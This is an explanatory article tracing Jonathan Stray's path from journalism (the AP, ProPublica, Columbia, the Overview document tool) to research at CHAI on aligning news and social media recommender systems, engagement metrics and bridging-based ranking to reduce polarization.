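# Jonathan Stray's move from journalism to recommender-system alignment at the Center for Human-Compatible AI

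## From news editing and teaching to the Center for Human-Compatible AI

Jonathan Stray is a computer scientist and former journalist who studies how the software that selects news and social media posts affects political conflict. He is a senior scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, that works on making AI systems serve human interests. He previously worked as an editor at the Associated Press (AP) and as a data journalist at the investigative newsroom ProPublica, and taught computing to journalists at Columbia University. His move is of interest because he had already asked, as a journalist, which stories a given person should see, and platforms such as Facebook and YouTube now use software to decide this for each user many times a day.

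A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as posts, videos or news stories, for each user. The large platforms rank items mostly by engagement, which means observable actions such as clicking, liking, commenting, sharing and continuing to watch. The software predicts how likely a user is to take these actions and puts the items with the highest predictions at the top. Alignment, a term from AI research, means making an AI system act on the values of the people it serves. Clicks can be a poor stand-in for those values, since people click on things they later regret and pass over things they would have been glad to know.

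### Career

Stray started writing graphics software in high school and later led research projects at Adobe Systems, according to a short profile, Software and Art's *Jonathan Stray* (2012). In his time off he travelled through Africa and Asia, began to write about what he saw, and found work as a freelance reporter. He moved to Hong Kong in 2009 and by the summer of 2010 had earned a master's degree in journalism from the University of Hong Kong. He already held a master's in computer science from the University of Toronto.

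Stray worked at the AP from October 2010 until 2012, where he worked out the technical side of interactive and multimedia stories. In JMSC's *MJ Graduate Becomes Interactive Newsroom Technology Manager for AP* (2010), a notice from his journalism school, he said he was particularly pleased that this was a newsroom position and not a programming job in a technology department. His own list of his work includes several ProPublica stories from 2013 to 2015. For one, on the seizure of workers' wages to pay old debts, he collected and analysed several million court records. For another, the Surgeon Scorecard, he did much of the statistical programming behind the first public analysis of complication rates for individual surgeons.

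Stray's teaching at Columbia overlapped with this work. He says he taught there for a decade, in a double master's degree in computer science and journalism. His main course, Frontiers of Computational Journalism, ran from about autumn 2012 to autumn 2018. At Columbia he also led the development of Workbench, a visual programming system that lets reporters collect, clean and analyse data without writing code.

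He then became a research fellow at the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together technology companies, academics and civil society groups. In 2020 he published papers on metrics and human values in recommender systems. CHAI (2021) announced him as a visiting scholar on 1 June 2021. His employer was the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a nonprofit that supports university research groups. He later became a senior scientist.

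### Overview and the computational journalism course

Two months into the AP job, in December 2010, Stray made a picture of 11,616 of the 391,832 reports in the Iraq War Logs, American military records that WikiLeaks had published. *Overview* (Brehmer, Ingram and colleagues, 2014), a paper Stray co-wrote, describes the work. Journalists had searched the logs for particular words and mapped the reports by time and place, but had not tried to analyse the text in bulk. Stray drew each report as a dot, placed it near reports with similar wording, and coloured it by its existing category. The dots fell into clusters that the categories did not capture. The reports marked "criminal incident", for example, included distinct groups about abductions and blindfolding.

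Overview, the software that followed, gave reporters a systematic way to open a cluster and read it, which the picture had not. The AP developed it with researchers at the University of British Columbia. The Knight Foundation's prize for the project was $475,000, according to JMSC's *MJ Alumnus Wins International Digital Media Innovation Prize* (2011).

Overview first turns each document into a list of word weights. A word's weight rises with how often it occurs in that document and falls with the number of documents in the collection that contain it, so "the" gets almost no weight and "blindfold" gets a high one. The software then compares documents by the angle between their lists, groups similar ones into clusters, groups those into larger clusters, and displays the result as a tree with keywords on each branch. The reporter reads a few documents from a branch, tags the branch or single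 documents, and moves on.

Jack Gillum, an AP reporter on campaign finance, used it during the 2012 presidential election. He had asked every federal agency what the Republican vice-presidential candidate, Paul Ryan, had lobbied for as a congressman, and had received almost 9,000 pages. Gillum found that Ryan had sought money from many of the programmes he was calling wasteful on the campaign trail (JMSC, 2013). Stray himself used a prototype on some 4,500 pages of declassified documents about private security contractors in Iraq. According to the European Journalism Observatory, some civilian deaths appeared to have gone unreported, and Stray raised the discrepancies with the State Department in follow-up interviews.

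The first outside user, the AP's bureau chief in Caracas, worked through 6,849 American diplomatic cables about Venezuela and found the system interesting but got no story from it. Of the six later cases that Brehmer and colleagues examined, five led to published stories, but these journalists had chosen to use Overview, so the count doesn't show how often it would help. The designers had expected reporters to "explore" a collection, but the more useful finding was that some reporters needed to be sure they had reviewed all of it, so the team added a button that showed every document still without a tag. In *What do Journalists do with Documents?*, Stray (2016) argued more generally that almost nobody had built language-processing tools that journalists actually used, partly because computer scientists lacked a good description of the problems journalists had.

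Stray applied the same technical ideas to the news feed in his teaching. In a lecture from the 2018 course, Columbia Journalism School's *Algorithms*, he called any system that picks content a filter, including the newspaper front page, Google News and Facebook. He then had the class estimate the "filter aperture", the fraction of available items that reaches one person. If between 1,000 and 100,000 English-language publishers each put out 10 to 1,000 items a day, the total is 10⁴ to 10⁸ items. Stray raised the lower figure to 10⁵ because one large publisher alone puts out about 10⁴. Someone who opens ten articles a day then sees between one item in ten thousand and one in ten million. He told the students that nobody is an informed citizen in the classic sense, and that the designer's problem is choosing which small piece to give each person.

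The algorithms came next, beginning with Reddit's ranking of comments. If the site simply sorted by the share of positive votes, a comment with three votes, all positive, would beat one with 290 out of 300. Reddit instead ranks by the lower end of a confidence interval, the range in which the share would probably fall if every user voted:

lower bound = [p + z²/2n − z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

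Here p is the observed share of positive votes, n is the number of votes, and z is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. Two positive votes out of three give a bound of about 21 per cent, while 200 out of 300, the same share, give about 61 per cent. Stray added that the exact formula hardly matters, because almost any penalty on items with few votes has nearly the same effect.

He went on to collaborative filtering, the method behind Amazon's product suggestions. It starts from a large, mostly empty table of users and items that records each rating, click or purchase. The software predicts a user's missing responses from their responses to items that other people treat similarly, then shows the items with the highest predicted scores. The calculation uses no information about the item itself, so the method works for hairbrushes as well as books. For news this is also a drawback, because the basic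 method doesn't consider whether a story is accurate or matters to the reader.

### "Who should see what when?"

Stray had proposed his own standard for choosing stories six years before that lecture, in Nieman Lab's *Who should see what when?* (2012), an essay for a Harvard project on the future of journalism. He argued that journalism is limited in most cases by the attention people can pay to it, and that no single set of headlines can represent everything that matters. Each day, the AP alone was producing about 15,000 original text stories, and Twitter users were posting 400 million tweets. Editors had given everybody the same stories because print and broadcasting left them no choice, and had come to treat this as an ideal.

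He drew on the philosopher John Dewey, who in 1927 defined a public as a group of people united by an issue that affects them. Each person belongs to many such publics at once. Stray proposed that a person should see a story if any of three tests is met:

- Interest: the person goes looking for it.
- Effects: it affects the person or a community to which the person belongs.
- Agency: the person might be able to do something about it.

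In an invented example, a news story reports that a town council will vote on Tuesday on closing a bus route. Amina, a nurse, rides that bus to her night shifts. She has not searched for news about it, but she should see the story before Tuesday because the closure would affect her and she could speak at the council meeting. Daniel lives in another city and has never heard of the route, but he sits on the regional board that awards transport grants. Only the agency test applies to him, and since Stray held that the right time for a story is when the reader can act, Daniel should see it when the board next meets. If he left the board, he would no longer need it. A system that ranks by predicted clicks could easily miss both of them, because neither often clicks on transport news.

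Stray wrote that the people building personalized news at the time were mostly technologists, and that they had chosen stories to maximize clicks. He argued that if news has a civic role, it should be selected on other principles.

The essay is much stronger on the principles than on how to carry them out. Search and subscription features can give readers the stories that interest them, but software can't easily determine whom a story affects or who could act on it, and Stray's main suggestion was to borrow marketers' targeting techniques. He also left out culture and the broadening of horizons because he considered the choice there fundamentally aesthetic. A larger omission, given his later work, is how readers on opposite sides of an issue regard each other. None of the tests covers this, so the motorists and bus riders of the invented town could all receive every story they need and still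 come to despise one another.

### Polarization, trust and the move to AI

Within a year, he published work on that kind of division. In February 2013 he made an interactive graph of the Twitter conversation about guns for *The Atlantic*, which showed extreme polarization. He spoke on data and conflict at a conflict-resolution symposium in Bologna that July, and in 2015 he ran a workshop on media polarization at Build Peace, a peacebuilding conference. During his fellowship at the Partnership on AI, he said in The New Modality's *Jonathan Stray, Writer & Researcher* that he was "deeply disturbed by increasing polarization". He said that each side feels the other is acting in bad faith and that both have been badly hurt. He had been concerned about polarization for at least eight years when he arrived at CHAI.

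It has also changed what he asks of journalism. In January 2025 Meta, the owner of Facebook, announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States. In *Meta Dropped Fact-Checking Because of Politics*, Stray and Sneider (2025) accepted that the motive was political but argued that the programme had been struggling anyway. They thought the fact-checkers were mostly accurate, and cited research in which politically balanced groups of laypeople reached much the same verdicts as the professionals. But the programme checked few posts and was slow to check them. In January 2020 the fact-checkers completed 302 checks of Facebook content nationwide, and PolitiFact, one of the partners, finished only nine of its 54 within a day of the post.

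The programme had also lost the trust of conservatives, who on Stray and Sneider's reading of the research were the people most exposed to falsehoods. They called it rational to distrust a censor who does not share your politics, and thought that fact-checking organizations should have visibly employed conservatives. Whether this would have worked is a guess, and they hedged it themselves with "may have". In the 2012 essay, the difficulty was getting a story to the people who needed it, whereas here accurate information reached some of those people and they did not believe it.

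Stray does not seem to have published an account of why he left journalism. On the In Reality podcast episode *In Democracy, You Can’t Avoid Conflicts*, recorded in early 2025, Eric Schurenberg asked him how his background in media had shaped his path. Stray replied that people experience little of the world at first hand, that most of what they know of it comes through media, and that machines increasingly decide which media they see. His answer explains why the subject matters to him, but not why he changed jobs. He also kept writing about journalism, and in 2024 he wrote about objectivity for Nieman Lab.

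The sequence of his work suggests a reason for the move, though this is only an inference. While at the AP, he wrote a blog post about the global financial system, *Journalism for makers*. He argued that forcing a few traders to resign would not improve the system much because markets are designed, and he wanted a journalism for the people who might redesign them. The same argument could apply to news feeds, and would give him a reason to build them as well as report on them. His objection to click-driven news also changed little after the move. On the podcast, he said that ranking by engagement is a popularity contest, which may be acceptable for choosing music but not for choosing news. In a 2021 notice, CHAI described his work there as the design of recommender systems "for better personalized news and information", a description that also largely fits the 2012 essay.

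## Why Stray treats recommender systems as an alignment problem

At the Partnership on AI, Stray put his objection to click-driven news into the language of AI research. In April 2020 he wrote a blog post, Partnership on AI's *Aligning AI to Human Values means Picking the Right Metrics*. He started from the fact that almost every AI system works by maximizing some number, and warned that maximizing the wrong one can do a lot of harm. The argument that he and his co-authors built on this has four steps:

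1. A recommender system maximizes something its operator can measure, such as clicks or viewing time.
2. This measure differs from what people value.
3. Because the system serves so many people, the difference does harm.
4. Alignment researchers study how to make a machine pursue what people want when nobody can write it down exactly, so their methods should help.

Alignment researchers are mostly thinking of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could match people at all intellectual tasks. Stray borrowed an example from Stuart Russell, the computer scientist who founded CHAI. Someone who asks a robot for coffee doesn't want it to kill anybody to get it. Stray thought the builders of news feeds had a similar difficulty turning a goal into code, and he called this problem "narrow alignment". He expected it to be much easier than aligning AGI, because engineers can watch how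 existing systems behave and correct them.

In the 2020 workshop paper *What are you optimizing for?*, Stray, Adler and Hadfield-Menell defined recommender alignment as fitting recommendations to the goals of users, system designers and society as a whole. The definition doesn't settle whose goals should take priority when they conflict. The 2021 version also credits Ivan Vendrov and Jeremy Nixon, whose employer had withheld their names from earlier versions.

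### The ranking score

Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, describe how most large recommenders work. Stray wrote this synthesis with 20 co-authors, some of them at Meta, Google and Spotify. The company first removes items that break its rules. Software then narrows what may be billions of items to a few hundred or a few thousand candidates, gives each one a score, and shows the user the highest scorers, often after rearranging them for variety. The score is typically a weighted combination of predictions. A very small version would be:

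score = w₁ × p(click) + w₂ × p(reply) + w₃ × p("worth my time")

Each p is the predicted probability of a response, and each w is a weight the company chooses. The last term predicts how the user would answer a survey question about the post.

Suppose post A is an insult that people rush to answer, and post B clearly explains a new tax rule. At first, the company gives clicks a weight of 1 and replies a weight of 5, and ignores the survey. It then adds the survey answer at a weight of 2.

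| | Click | Reply | "Worth my time" | Score without survey | Score with survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| Post B | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 1.70 |

Post A's first score is 0.30 + 5 × 0.10, and the survey adds 2 × 0.20. Post B gains 2 × 0.70 and moves ahead. The two posts would tie at a survey weight of 1, so Post B ranks first only if the company chooses a higher weight, and the predictions don't determine what that weight should be.

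The example also makes the survey look more useful than it is in practice. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which Stray co-wrote, reports that one platform's predictions of users' survey answers typically had a correlation of only about 0.2 with their actual answers, where 1 would be a perfect match. Companies observe clicks all the time but can survey only a small fraction of users, so they have much less data for predicting survey answers than for predicting clicks.

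### Values engineering

Companies had been adjusting their scores in this way for years, and the workshop paper gave the practice a name, values engineering. Clickbait shows the three steps:

- Identify: designers notice that misleading titles draw people into videos that they soon leave, and they define "clickbait".
- Operationalize: people label examples, and engineers use these to train a classifier, a program that estimates whether a new item belongs to the category.
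- Adjust: engineers use the classifier to reduce the amount of clickbait. They can make this an extra objective when they train the recommender, favour new versions that show less of it, or lower the rank of individual items.

Companies had first tried simpler measures, such as how long a person stayed on a page before returning to the feed. Stray and colleagues report that trained classifiers worked better, and that companies had applied the same approach to less obvious goals. Spotify, for example, defined a playlist as fair if it contained artists at different levels of popularity. *The New York Times* used a classifier for "toxicity" to sort readers' comments before a person reviewed them, although such classifiers can misread text in ways biased by race and gender.

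Stray and his co-authors accepted that values engineering had worked for a variety of problems, but objected that it is reactive. Designers deal with problems one at a time, often after they have spread, and each repair can take months or years. A repair may also cause a new problem. For example, a company that switches from maximizing clicks to maximizing time in the app may reduce clickbait but increase addiction. And since designers have to notice a problem before they can work on it, the process favours the concerns and moral views of designers and their friends.

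They proposed four alternatives. The first was better measures of alignment, including standard tests for comparing recommenders and the well-being surveys that governments already use. Stray's blog post gives the central question of many such surveys: "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?"

Participation would give users and others a say in the design. In the authors' example, a volunteer food delivery service had drivers, donors, recipients and staff each build a model of their own preferences. The models then voted on how to match donations with recipients, giving more points to the options they ranked higher. The project's researchers reported that the new system distributed food better and that people thought it was fairer.

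Interactive value learning would replace fixed sets of labels with a continuing exchange between user and software. One technique the authors suggest, inverse reward design, comes from earlier work by Hadfield-Menell. It treats a designer's stated goal as evidence of what the designer wanted, so the machine need not follow that goal literally in situations the designer never considered.

Their last proposal was to rely on deliberative judgment. A recommender could show people a summary of what they had watched in the past month, give them time to reflect, and ask how well their viewing matched their goals. Many people say they watch more television than they later think was good for them, so their considered answers may be a better guide to what they value than their clicks.

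Interactive learning draws the most on technical alignment research. The well-being measures come from public policy, and participation has its own tradition in design, so both would make sense to someone who had never heard of AI alignment. Interactive learning also depends on people interacting with the system, but Cunningham and colleagues found that on most platforms only a few per cent of users touch any ranking control beyond following accounts. They cite an internal Meta document on a setting that hides the number of likes. Only 0.72 per cent of people turned it on themselves, but 35 per cent left it on when it was the default. Some of the experts they brought together hoped that an AI assistant could take requests in ordinary language, while others doubted that people who don't use simple controls would write out requests.

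### YouTube and Facebook

Stray's 2020 post described two companies that had changed what they maximized. Between 2012 and 2016, YouTube suppressed clickbait even while trying to reach a billion hours of viewing a day. From around 2015 it also added measures of "user satisfaction" and "social responsibility". YouTube had not explained these measures, so Stray couldn't judge how well they worked. It has since described a model that predicts how each user would answer a survey about a video, much like the last term in the formula above. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a test in which YouTube lowered the rank of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. Viewing time was down 0.5 per cent after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and was rising relative to a comparison group.

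His other case was Facebook, whose chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced in January 2018 that the News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions" (MSI). Zuckerberg cited research that contact with people we care about can be good for well-being. Stray pieced together the method from public statements. Facebook wanted to improve well-being, took meaningful interactions as a measurable stand-in, surveyed thousands of people about what they found meaningful, and trained a model to predict it. He presented this as a detailed example of how a large platform could build well-being into its ranking. But he pointed out that Facebook had not consulted users about the choice of measure, and he thought the biggest weakness was that it had published no evaluation of the results.

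In 2021 the whistleblower Frances Haugen disclosed internal documents that revealed many of the details. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, reported that the company had a second, less publicized motive. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook. The new system gave a like one point, an emoji reaction or a plain reshare five, and a "significant" comment 30.

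In the CNN Business report *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, Metz explains how Facebook arrived at these numbers in little more than a month. The company surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries, who said that whom they interacted with mattered more than the type of interaction. But it also used experiments on how many more posts people would write if they received extra likes or comments, which measure activity rather than meaning. A comment counted as significant if it contained about five different words, and interactions between strangers counted for 0.3 of the full value. A five-word insult from a stranger therefore earned 30 × 0.3 = 9 points, while an ordinary like earned one point before any such adjustment.

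Facebook's researchers concluded that publishers and political parties were turning towards outrage because it drew comments and reactions. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from 50 to 80 per cent negative. Publishers and parties have an interest in blaming Facebook, but outside research makes their accounts plausible. In *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (2021), Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden found that posts about the opposing political side drew especially many comments and reactions, above all "angry" reactions. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2018 internal survey of 100,000 people that found no difference in well-being between users with the new ranking and a group that had gone six months without it.

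The documents support Stray's claim that measures drift away from what people value. He had described MSI as a correction to engagement, but it turned out to be largely another measure of engagement. The documents give much less support to his remedy. In the 2020 post he responded to the fear of runaway optimization by saying that people supervise these systems and are free to change the objective. Facebook staff found the fault and proposed fixes. In spring 2020 the company removed part of the boost for widely reshared posts on civic and health topics, but Zuckerberg did not want to extend the change if it reduced MSI. With better methods he might have learned more about what users valued, but he would still have had the same reason to refuse.

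This conflict may be weaker over longer periods. Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer quality controls. After a month, they were more active than other users, viewing about 0.4 per cent more posts, but after two years they were less active. Platforms typically test changes for one or two weeks, so they would miss this effect and could reject a change that was good for both their users and their business.

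### Clicks and stated wishes

Before they worked with Stray, Vendrov and Nixon made a related case in *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, written in 2019 for the forum of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most useful ways of doing good. An engineer who worked on Netflix's recommender replied that he did not know what "aligned" meant. He wrote that people would certainly prefer Netflix's suggestions to random ones, and that without a way to measure alignment, nobody could tell whether a change had improved it. He added that Netflix already has a reason to give people what they are willing to pay for, because it earns money from subscriptions. If suggestions based on what people say they want made more of them cancel, it would be unclear which choice showed their true preference.

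Other commenters answered that beating random selection is a very low bar. One had been trying to turn off YouTube's recommendations because they made him watch more than he wanted to. In an article summarized in CHAI's *What Does it Mean to Give Someone What They Want?* (2022), Stray, Luke Thorburn and Priyanjana Bengani similarly argued that one cannot learn what people want, or what is best for them, by watching their choices.

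Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested how far engagement-based ranking differs from what users say they want. CHAI funded the study, and the authors thank Stray for feedback. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American users of Twitter, now called X. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown and the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. They mixed the two sets and asked about every tweet, including whether the person wanted to see tweets like it.

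Overall, people slightly preferred the tweets the engagement ranking picked, by 0.06 standard deviations (SD), a unit based on the usual spread of answers. But Milli and colleagues found that people rated the ranking's choices of political tweets 0.18 SD lower than the latest ones. The tweets it picked also expressed more anger, by 0.47 SD, and more hostility to the other political side, by 0.24 SD. Engagement therefore seems to be a tolerable guide to what people say they want in general but a poor one in politics. This is a narrower claim than the second step of Stray's argument.

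The authors then reranked each person's tweets by their stated wishes. This feed was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side hardly changed. The authors had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, half of them selected for engagement, so a real platform might do better. Still, people's considered wishes can be partisan too, which is a problem for any plan that relies on deliberative judgment alone.

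The engineer's question therefore has a fairly good answer for single posts. Cunningham and colleagues drew on a one-day workshop whose 18 participants included representatives of seven platforms. Five of those platforms already used surveys about individual items. The practice is less common elsewhere, and a commentary from the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls it "far from pervasive". In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted "worth your time" survey answers to its ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12 per cent.

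Measuring a recommender's effect on a person's life is much harder. Cunningham and colleagues found that changes to ranking typically move broad measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 SD over one to six months. A simple experiment needs about 6,300 people in each of two groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 SD. Stray had recommended measures like life satisfaction in 2020, but few organizations other than the largest platforms could use them to choose between two versions of a feed.

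### Lessons for more capable AI

Vendrov and Nixon's main reason for working on recommenders was to help align AGI. They argued that both problems require machines to learn from human feedback, understand wishes expressed in ordinary language and withstand manipulation, and that researchers can use recommenders to test ideas on billions of users. They guessed that solving recommender alignment would solve 1 to 10 per cent of AGI alignment, though Vendrov said he had very low confidence that the post's numbers meant anything. The two also worried that success with feeds would make people trust more powerful systems too readily.

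A commenter whom Vendrov and Nixon identify as Rohin replied that anyone mainly concerned about AGI should do whatever helps most with AGI, and that he did not expect this to be work on recommenders. He also doubted that most recommenders plan. He thought they mostly repeat what worked before, whereas the worry about AGI is about machines that find new ways to reach a goal. Vendrov and Nixon answered that a small but growing share of recommenders could already carry out new sequences of actions.

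In his 2020 post, Stray treated narrow alignment as worthwhile in itself and said only that it might also teach researchers something important about aligning AGI. His case for working on feeds would hold even if it didn't. There is some reason to doubt that the lessons would transfer. He thought feeds were easier to align because engineers can learn from a system's mistakes after releasing it, but with a sufficiently powerful AI, the first serious mistake might be one that nobody could correct.

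### The evidence of harm

Rohin's other objection, which was more damaging, was that Vendrov and Nixon gave unconvincing evidence for their claims that recommenders were extremely addictive, harmed relationships, reduced cognitive capacity and radicalized people. One of their sources, for example, was about the effect of phones on thinking, and he asked why recommenders should be blamed rather than email. In October 2021 Vendrov and Nixon added a note conceding that the evidence of specific harms was "quite weak and speculative".

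They maintained that some changes, such as ranking by people's considered judgments, would probably do good even if recommenders had caused no harm. Rohin replied that without a definite problem to solve, it is hard to know whether a change will help. For example, if a recommender took requests in plain language, people might ask it for proof that their opponents are terrible.

The 2022 synthesis makes more cautious claims about harm than the 2019 post. Stray and colleagues report conflicting evidence on well-being. People who deactivated their social media accounts for four weeks felt somewhat better, but a study of more than 2,000 students associated social media use with greater life satisfaction and social trust. Most such studies did not separate the effects of ranking from those of everything else people do on these sites.

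Stray and his coauthors wrote about values rather than harms, partly because a recommender has to select something, and a rule against false news doesn't determine which true stories to show. This is a better foundation for Stray's argument than the claim of harm in its third step, because it requires only that recommenders could serve people better than they do. It also brings him back to his 2012 essay. In the synthesis, he and his coauthors cite the essay's tests for who should see a story and acknowledge that nobody had yet turned such ideas into working algorithms.

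Weak evidence of harm also doesn't show that there is no harm. Cunningham and colleagues warn against reading too much into experiments that find no effect, because these compare individual users and can miss changes in what publishers produce. Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, described such a change in a 2018 email to Facebook, writing that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". An experiment that changed the ranking for only some readers would not have detected this, because both groups would have had the same worse posts to choose from.

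## Polarization, conflict and bridging-based ranking

Stray's main worry about the pressure on publishers that Peretti described is that it can make political conflict worse. He wants platforms to make conflict more constructive rather than end it, a goal he set in *Designing Recommender Systems to Depolarize* (Stray, 2021). *First Monday* published the paper in 2022.

### Constructive conflict

The goal comes from conflict transformation, a school of thought among peacebuilders, who use non-violent means to reconcile divided groups. This school treats conflict as a normal part of how societies change and tries to alter how people conduct it, whereas conflict resolution tries to end it. Stray told Justin Hendrix, in *Can social media help depolarize divided nations?* (2021), that democracy is an example, because people vote instead of hitting each other with sticks. He also compared good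 and bad arguments between two people, saying that after a good one they may still disagree, but they understand where they disagree and respect each other.

To judge whether a conflict is getting worse, Stray looks mainly at affective polarization, which means warmth towards one's own political side combined with dislike of the other. In the invented town with the threatened bus route, motorists and bus riders can disagree about policy, such as how to spend the transport budget, without being affectively polarized. The town becomes affectively polarized if the riders come to see motorists as selfish people whom nobody should trust or befriend. Researchers usually measure affective polarization with a feeling thermometer, a survey question that asks how warmly a person feels towards each party, from 0 to 100. Someone who gives their own party 80 and the other party 25 has a gap of 55 points.

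In *The Algorithmic Management of Polarization and Violence on Social Media*, Stray, Iyer and Puig Larrauri (2023) begin with dislike rather than disagreement. They explain that as a conflict escalates, people stop responding to a particular threat and start resisting an enemy they consider immoral, which prepares the way for violence. They see disagreement over policy as part of democratic debate and sometimes necessary to achieve justice. The link between dislike and violence is less certain than this account suggests. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, the report on Stray's field experiment, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that some scholars find limited evidence that affective polarization increases support for political violence or undemocratic norms.

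### Where platforms could intervene

The 2021 paper considers three parts of a platform. Moderation determines which posts are available, ranking determines who sees them, and the user interface determines how people can respond.

A popular proposal was to show people more posts from the other side, on the theory that recommenders had enclosed them in "filter bubbles" of agreeable content. Stray told Hendrix that the theory was plausible but seemed to be false. Studies had found that news selected by algorithms was no less diverse than news selected by people, and American polarization was rising fastest among older people, who use the internet less. Showing people more opposing posts could also backfire if those posts were hostile. In one experiment, people subscribed for a month to a few news sources from the other side, and affective polarization fell by about one point. Stray estimated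 that it had been rising by about half a point a year. He suggested that platforms might do better by picking civil posts from the other side, with classifiers like those they already had for detecting bullying and hate speech.

Stray had doubts about this too, because nobody was known to have tried it at scale, and a method that worked in the United States might fail in Azerbaijan. He was more confident that platforms should measure polarization. They could ask users feeling-thermometer questions and compare the answers across versions of a product. Eventually they might train a model to predict how a post would affect a particular person's polarization, and rank posts by that prediction. He called this "kind of a scary thought", but argued that platforms might have no choice, because a recommender that maximizes engagement alone may increase division as a side effect.

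Iyer had worked at Facebook and Puig Larrauri in peacebuilding, and the paper they wrote with Stray is more sceptical of moderation. One of their examples is a rumour, spread on Facebook in 2014, that two Muslim men had raped a Buddhist woman in Mandalay, Myanmar. A mob gathered outside the men's teashop, and two people died in the violence that followed. A rule against hate speech can easily miss a post like this, because the rule must still let people hear about real crimes. The authors add that moderation is always less accurate in some languages than in others, so it will favour one side when the two sides speak different languages.

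They would rather platforms stopped using comments, shares and viewing time to decide how far posts on sensitive topics spread. When Facebook removed predicted comments and shares from its ranking of political posts, "angry" reactions fell by more than half, while visits fell by only 0.18 per cent. The proposals also include new buttons. In a laboratory experiment, people were more willing to click "respect" than "like" on a comment they disagreed with. New accounts would have to earn some trust before reaching large numbers of strangers, and platforms could support peacebuilders who join heated conversations. Platforms could also promote posts that people on both sides value.

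### How bridging works

In *Bridging-Based Ranking* (2022), Aviv Ovadya, a researcher on technology and democracy, proposed bridging-based ranking as a general alternative to ranking by engagement. He defined it as ranking that rewards behaviour that bridges divides. Ovadya and Thorburn (2023), in *Bridging Systems*, worked out how to apply the idea to social media, online consultations and face-to-face deliberation. The idea of bridging as a ranking method is theirs, but they credit Stray with the goal of conflict transformation and with the proposal to check results by building the feeling thermometer into platforms, where a company could link people's answers to the posts they had just seen.

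Suppose a platform's users fall into two equal groups. Post X is approved by 90 per cent of the first group and 10 per cent of the second, and post Y by 45 per cent of each. Ranking by average approval puts post X first, by 50 to 45. A simple bridging ranker could instead score each post by its lower figure, which would put post Y first, by 45 to 10. The writer of post X could then raise its score only by winning over more of the second group.

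Real users don't come in two labelled groups, and one side may be much more active than the other. Community Notes, a feature of Twitter (now called X), has a way of dealing with this. Users write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other users rate how helpful the notes are. From the pattern of ratings, the software estimates where each rater and each note falls on a spectrum of opinion. In simplified form, it fits this equation:

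rating = baseline + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's position × note's position)

The last term accounts for the ratings that people give because a note suits their side. The software displays a note only if its helpfulness is still high after this adjustment.

If posts X and Y were notes, and four-fifths of the raters came from the first group, the raw approval of X would rise to 74 per cent (0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 10). The equation would correct for the raters' politics and bring the estimate back to about 50. Y would still get about 45, so this rule is less strict than taking the lower figure. Neither note would be likely to appear, because the feature shows only notes that raters widely agree are good, as Stray, Iyer and Puig Larrauri explain.

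Organizers have also used bridging in a much more violent conflict. According to *Peace in the digital age*, a 2025 article from the peace institute ICIP, the Alliance for Middle East Peace held online dialogues between Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. The dialogues produced five demands to world leaders, each with more than 90 per cent support on both sides. Peacebuilders are more likely than most people to find common ground.

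### Experiments on ranking and polarization

Bridging can help only if changing the feed changes how people feel about their opponents. The 2021 paper says that social media does not seem to be the main driver of polarization at the national level, but could still be a useful place to intervene. Stray told Hendrix about two experiments in which researchers asked people to stay off Facebook. In the United States, staying off for a month before the 2018 elections slightly reduced an index of polarization. In Bosnia and Herzegovina, people who stayed off during a week of genocide remembrance were more polarized than those who did not, because the people they knew offline were so alike.

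During the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta changed what users of Facebook and Instagram saw. One experiment restored chronological order, another removed reshared posts, a third showed people less from like-minded sources, and a fourth removed political advertisements. Stray and colleagues report in their 2026 paper that none of these changes had a detectable effect on polarization. In the experiment on like-minded sources, for example, polarization had not measurably changed after two months. Removing reshares did reduce how much people saw from untrustworthy sources, but it did not measurably change their political attitudes.

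More recent work on X had a similar result. In a 2026 *Nature* paper, Gauthier and colleagues switched users between the platform's algorithmic and chronological feeds. According to Stray and colleagues, this had mixed effects on engagement and political opinions but did not change affective polarization.

Piccardi and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, thought that changes such as a chronological feed were too diffuse, because they alter everything a person sees and hostile political posts may be only a small part of it. They used a browser extension to rerank these posts in people's feeds on X. Participants who saw more of them felt colder towards the other side, while those who saw fewer felt warmer. The change was about 2.1 points on the 100-point thermometer after ten days, whereas American polarization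 has risen by about 0.6 points a year in recent decades. Ten days is too short to show whether the effect lasts, but Stray's own six-month experiment also found a small reduction in polarization of 1.5 points.

Together, the experiments suggest that it matters which posts a ranker moves, and that merely switching off the algorithm does little. A study on Bluesky, a smaller social network, supports the first point. Northwestern University (2026) reports that William Brady and his co-authors tested several feeds there in the eight weeks around the 2024 US election. Engagement-based ranking increased moral outrage and political content and made people worse at perceiving social norms. A chronological feed and one that diversified extreme content exposed them to less contentious posts. These findings are evidence that ranking changes what people see, which is easier to show than a change in how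 they feel about their opponents.

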